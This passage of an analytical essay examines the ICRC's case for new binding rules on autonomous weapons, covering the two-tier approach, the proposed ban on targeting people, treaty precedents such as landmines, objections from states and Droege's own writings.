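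It is unclear whether the ICRC's ban would cover a more common type of munition, one that was trained in a laboratory to recognise radars and no longer changes. In May 2023 the ICRC said its ban would "perhaps" cover weapons controlled by machine learning in general. The 2025 paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. A ban that broad would cover much of modern image recognition in weapons, so a treaty would have to settle whether it includes these munitions.

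### Weapons that target people

The proposed ban on targeting people goes beyond existing law. Soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too sick or badly wounded to fight. If an infantry company is in the desert with no civilians for miles around, IHL allows the enemy to shell it. The ICRC would still forbid using munitions with a human target profile against the company, even if they were more accurate than shells. Russia made a more general argument of this kind when it told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm that IHL is concerned with.

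The ICRC replies that even on the ridge some soldiers will surrender or be wounded, and that the munition may be unable to distinguish someone laying down a rifle from someone about to fire one. Armies that used such weapons in large numbers might leave no survivors, and IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL.

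This shows that the risk is serious, but not that every such attack would be unlawful. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, but the gunner chooses where and when it lands and can look first, whereas a loitering munition may strike long after anyone last assessed the scene. The argument is therefore stronger for long flights over wide areas than for a two-minute flight over a ridge.

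The ICRC's better answer is to accept that its rules would add to existing law. States have often banned weapons that had some lawful uses. They outlawed anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. On this view, the question is whether a weapon's military value justifies the danger. In August 2026 the ICRC added dangers outside the battlefield. Police forces might adopt autonomous weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might get hold of them.

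The ICRC also argues that timing matters, because bans have worked best on weapons that nobody had yet fielded, such as blinding lasers, while military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. The ethical argument fits the proposed rule less well, because the ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to strike a tank, whose crew would also die through a machine process. The line between people and objects makes more sense as a legal precaution, because a tank is easier to identify than a soldier's intentions.

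Some states accept two tiers without the ban on targeting people. On 3 September Switzerland made "the essential logic of the two-tier approach" one of its tests for the revised draft, and on a preliminary reading found that the draft passed, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland had wanted a more ambitious text. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada were also ready to work with the draft or accept it, and voiced fewer regrets. The draft's first tier essentially covered weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with IHL. The draft was a compromise and, as France and Portugal pointed out, not a treaty, so some of these states might still support a ban on targeting people in treaty negotiations. Türkiye also joined the consensus, but insisted that the Group's work should neither lead to a legally binding instrument nor form the basis of one.

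## The case for a legally binding instrument

Hardly any state denies that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, so the ICRC has to explain why a treaty is also needed. It gave the Group its fullest explanation in March 2022, in the statement with the wrong year in its heading. Droege also supported new rules under her own name that year, though in more general terms. An article she co-wrote expressed less optimism about new law.

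### From existing law to a treaty

The CCW's parties reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC starts from that agreement. IHL doesn't mention these weapons, but it covers all weapons and already forbids some autonomous ones. It is difficult to work out what the law requires of the people who use autonomous weapons.

Suppose two armies buy the same loitering munition. One reads the duty to take precautions as requiring an operator who watches the flight and can call off the strike, while the other believes it is enough for a commander to have checked the area before launch. Both claim to follow the rule, and its wording doesn't settle which is right. In 2022 the ICRC told the Group that fundamental questions about the role of humans in applying the law were still unresolved after eight years of meetings. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General*,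 issued in October 2023, Spoljaric and Guterres wrote that without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

The ICRC then asked whether political commitments would be precise enough to stop states developing weapons that others consider illegal, and whether they would identify the conditions for lawful use. It also asked whether states would trust one another to honour these commitments, and whether they would have any recourse if a state did not. The ICRC evidently expected the answers to be no. It added that eight years of discussions suggested that non-binding measures alone would be neither effective nor timely.

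Precision depends on drafting more than on legal status, since even a non-binding declaration can set a maximum flight time in minutes. The eight years don't prove much either. The Group had agreed on little beyond general principles, so states had hardly tried detailed non-binding measures, let alone seen them fail.

A government that gives up a useful weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. A treaty helps because the other parties can hold a rival legally responsible for breaking it, whereas a state that drops a political commitment risks only its reputation. But even a treaty offers little reassurance if nobody can detect violations. Depending on its software, the same drone might let a person choose the target or select it without human input, and in 2024 the ICRC found claims of autonomous strikes extremely difficult to verify. Its March 2022 statement does not propose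 inspections.

The ICRC also saw the negotiations themselves as an opportunity to resolve the legal and ethical questions. Negotiating a treaty makes an answer more likely because negotiators have to choose wording, whereas delegates can debate human control for years without deciding anything. Negotiators may still avoid a question by choosing vague words or by deleting disputed ones, as the Group did with "predictability".

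The ICRC also sees a risk in delay, because armies may adopt practices that erode the protection people already have. Part of IHL is custom, which develops from what states do and accept as law. If many armies begin to use autonomous weapons with few restrictions and nobody objects, they may gradually change what others regard as lawful.

The ICRC also sees a role for non-binding measures. The ICRC (2021) wrote that policy standards and good-practice guidance could complement new law, and in 2022 it told the Group that such measures would be most useful for putting new rules into operation. For example, a treaty might require users to understand what will trigger a weapon, and a guide could explain which tests demonstrate this. Armies could revise the guide as the technology changes without reopening the treaty.

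Manufacturers might also benefit. In June 2026 the ICRC argued that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. An ICRC interviewee similarly said in Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* that industry needs guidance as much as armies do.

### The landmine precedent

The ICRC's main precedent is the regulation of landmines, which it regards as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A CCW protocol restricted their use in 1980, and the parties tightened it in 1996. Most states then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997.

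The ICRC takes this history as evidence that states have already found general law insufficient for weapons that their victims trigger. It also sees a gap, because the treaties cover mines but leave the underlying process largely unregulated. An army that has renounced anti-personnel mines could still use a drone that waits for a person to come into view and then attacks.

The 1997 landmine ban offers less support for negotiating a treaty through the CCW. Its supporters negotiated it outside the convention, without the consensus rule, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The five EU members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Governments can therefore abandon legal commitments too when they feel threatened, although each of the five had to give formal notice and wait six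 months.

Mines are also a poor example of acting early, because they had been injuring people for decades before states banned them. For that argument the ICRC relies on blinding lasers and on the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed certain exploding bullets. But Droege and Eirini Giorgou write in *How international humanitarian law develops* (2022) that the declaration rested on reciprocity and intentionally did not apply to colonial warfare.

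The same article cites the history of poison gas, which supports both sides of the debate. The Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, yet armies used it widely in the First World War. States adopted a new protocol in 1925, and Droege and Giorgou credit it with largely sparing soldiers and civilians from gas in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably also helped. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise depend on whether warring states expected their enemies to respond in kind.

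### Objections to a treaty

Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions, and the United States would rather work out how existing law applies. The ICRC answered this kind of objection in August 2022 by recalling that states created the CCW because the general principles of IHL "have not always proved sufficient" to prevent severe harm from some weapons. Droege and Giorgou note that states adopted the 1929 convention on prisoners of war for a similar reason, to remedy gaps and imprecision in the Hague rules.

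But a government could accept all this and still prefer non-binding guidance. If the only problem is that states read the law differently, a common interpretation might be enough, and it would not need ratification. The ICRC has a better case where it openly wants to change the law, because guidance on existing law can't create new bans. In August 2026 the ICRC described the prohibitions and restrictions it wanted as "additional and complementary to existing IHL".

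Some states also argue that there is too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new rules. The ICRC replied in 2022 that victim-activated weapons have well-documented dangers because their effects are hard to predict and control. Evidence on newer weapons is still limited. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, some armies use fully autonomous systems, such as anti-missile systems on warships, but nobody is known to have used them against people. Al-Monitor likewise reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case of such use.

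The mine comparison only partly answers the objection. A mine can lie in the ground for decades and explode under a child, whereas a munition that targets radars may fly for an hour and then destroy itself. Experience with mines is therefore good evidence for limiting how long a weapon stays active and for keeping people out of its target profile, but weaker evidence about short flights against military equipment. If the purpose of a binding instrument is to prevent attacks on people, the absence of confirmed attacks is no reason to wait.

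Singapore's delegate had warned that a treaty could hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. The ICRC's papers address this objection only indirectly. In the 2023 joint call, Spoljaric and Guterres argued that clear red lines "will benefit all States", as UN News reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In June 2026 the ICRC cited biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as evidence that treaties work.

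The United States, Russia and China all belong to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, but none of them has joined the bans on anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. A ban without the major powers can still discredit a weapon and shrink its market, but it offers less protection to people in wars those powers fight. That is a good reason for the ICRC to prefer a forum that includes all three.

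The remaining objection is that early rules could block weapons that would spare civilians. The United States argued in a 2018 paper to the Group that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate, and that munitions that deactivate themselves would leave fewer dangers behind. The ICRC replied to such claims in June 2026, writing that the most technologically sophisticated current conflicts had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians.

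This is a warning against trusting manufacturers, but it doesn't settle whether a particular weapon is more precise. An army can destroy a city with accurate weapons, and the destruction might have been worse with inaccurate ones. A more direct answer is that the proposal is modest in scope. The renewed appeal of August 2026 did not call for a blanket ban, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). An accurate munition for use against tanks would remain legal within limits. The objection still applies to the ban on targeting people.

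### From "new rules" to a new protocol

In March 2022 the ICRC asked for new binding rules and trusted states to find a way to start negotiating them, without setting a date. By May 2023 it wanted negotiations to be formally launched. In their joint call of October 2023, Spoljaric and Guterres added a deadline, asking world leaders to begin negotiations and "conclude such negotiations by 2026". They addressed world leaders in general, not only the parties to the CCW, and did not name a forum in that request.

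The advocacy paper of June 2026 was the most specific, because in it the ICRC named both the forum and the legal form. It asked the CCW's parties to use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Two months later the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, a year after the talks were supposed to have ended. "Negotiations must begin now", Spoljaric and Guterres wrote in their renewed joint appeal, quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Review Conference in November did not grant that mandate.

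The ICRC is not known to have endorsed moving the talks out of the CCW. Spoljaric came closest in May 2025, when she urged delegates at the UN consultations to consider how to proceed "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings". She was open to pursuing several routes at once, including the CCW. In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC wanted a General Assembly resolution, but only to reaffirm that negotiations were urgent.

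By August the ICRC's president and the secretary-general were calling the Group's three years of work "the ideal basis" for negotiations and saying it must not be lost, according to the UN (2026) record of the briefing on their appeal. Campaigners had less faith in the convention. Before the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots warned that the CCW had long struggled to agree on bold action and now faced "concerted efforts to undermine its work".

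### What Droege has written under her own name

The ICRC seldom asks for new law. One of its presidents said that doing so is "not a call we make often, or lightly", in an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. Droege was similarly cautious in a 2022 article for the Fletcher Forum, a journal of international affairs. She argued that IHL had adapted well to civil wars and to conflicts with armed groups, and thought that attempts to overhaul its basic balance between military necessity and humanity were unlikely to protect people better.

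In *Addressing Modern-Day Armed Conflicts*, Droege called autonomous weapons an area "which does require further development". She had just said that the need for new law on cyber operations depended partly on whether states were willing to clarify the existing rules, but she attached no such condition to autonomous weapons. She wrote that existing law does limit their use but "does not have all the answers", and the ICRC's June 2026 paper uses nearly the same phrase.

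The passage is a single paragraph and does not go as far as the ICRC's statements. Droege reported that the legal and ethical problems had prompted the ICRC to call for new rules, but she did not specify what those rules should prohibit, or where and by when states should negotiate them. The article's summary does include the expectation that IHL will keep adapting to new technologies, including through treaty-making. Droege signed the article as chief legal officer, so her personal opinion is hard to separate from the institution's.

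The article with Giorgou appeared that November in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, a journal published on the ICRC's behalf. Its 42 pages cover the development of IHL as a whole. Droege and Giorgou write in the abstract, which does not mention autonomous weapons, that the environment "does not appear propitious for new legally binding norms", but that such norms are still "both necessary and possible". A footnote cites a 2021 ICRC text in which Peter Maurer, then the organisation's president, discussed the role of humans in life-and-death decisions.

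Droege and Giorgou's article differs from the March 2022 statement mainly in being less confident. The ICRC told the Group it was confident that states would find a way to start negotiations, while Droege and Giorgou said only that new norms were possible. An academic article can be franker than a statement to diplomats, which has to encourage them. The article's footnotes also show how long new norms can take. The ICRC proposed draft rules to protect civilians in 1957, but states did not adopt the two Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which contain many such rules, until 1977.

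The listings for two podcasts featuring Droege do not give her views on autonomous weapons. Eve Massingham interviewed her for Law and the Future of War's *The ICRC's perspective on new technology and international humanitarian law*. The episode notes list autonomous weapons among the topics, along with nuclear weapons, cyber operations and weapon reviews. Droege also spoke with Giorgou and Elizabeth Rushing in an ICRC podcast, *How does international humanitarian law develop?*, whose listing does not mention autonomous weapons.

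Droege's blog post of October 2026 is the most direct of her signed texts, at least in its title and summary. In 2022 she reported the ICRC's demand for new rules, but in the post she herself says that states "must establish rules on autonomous weapons", though she does not specify in the summary that the rules should be binding.
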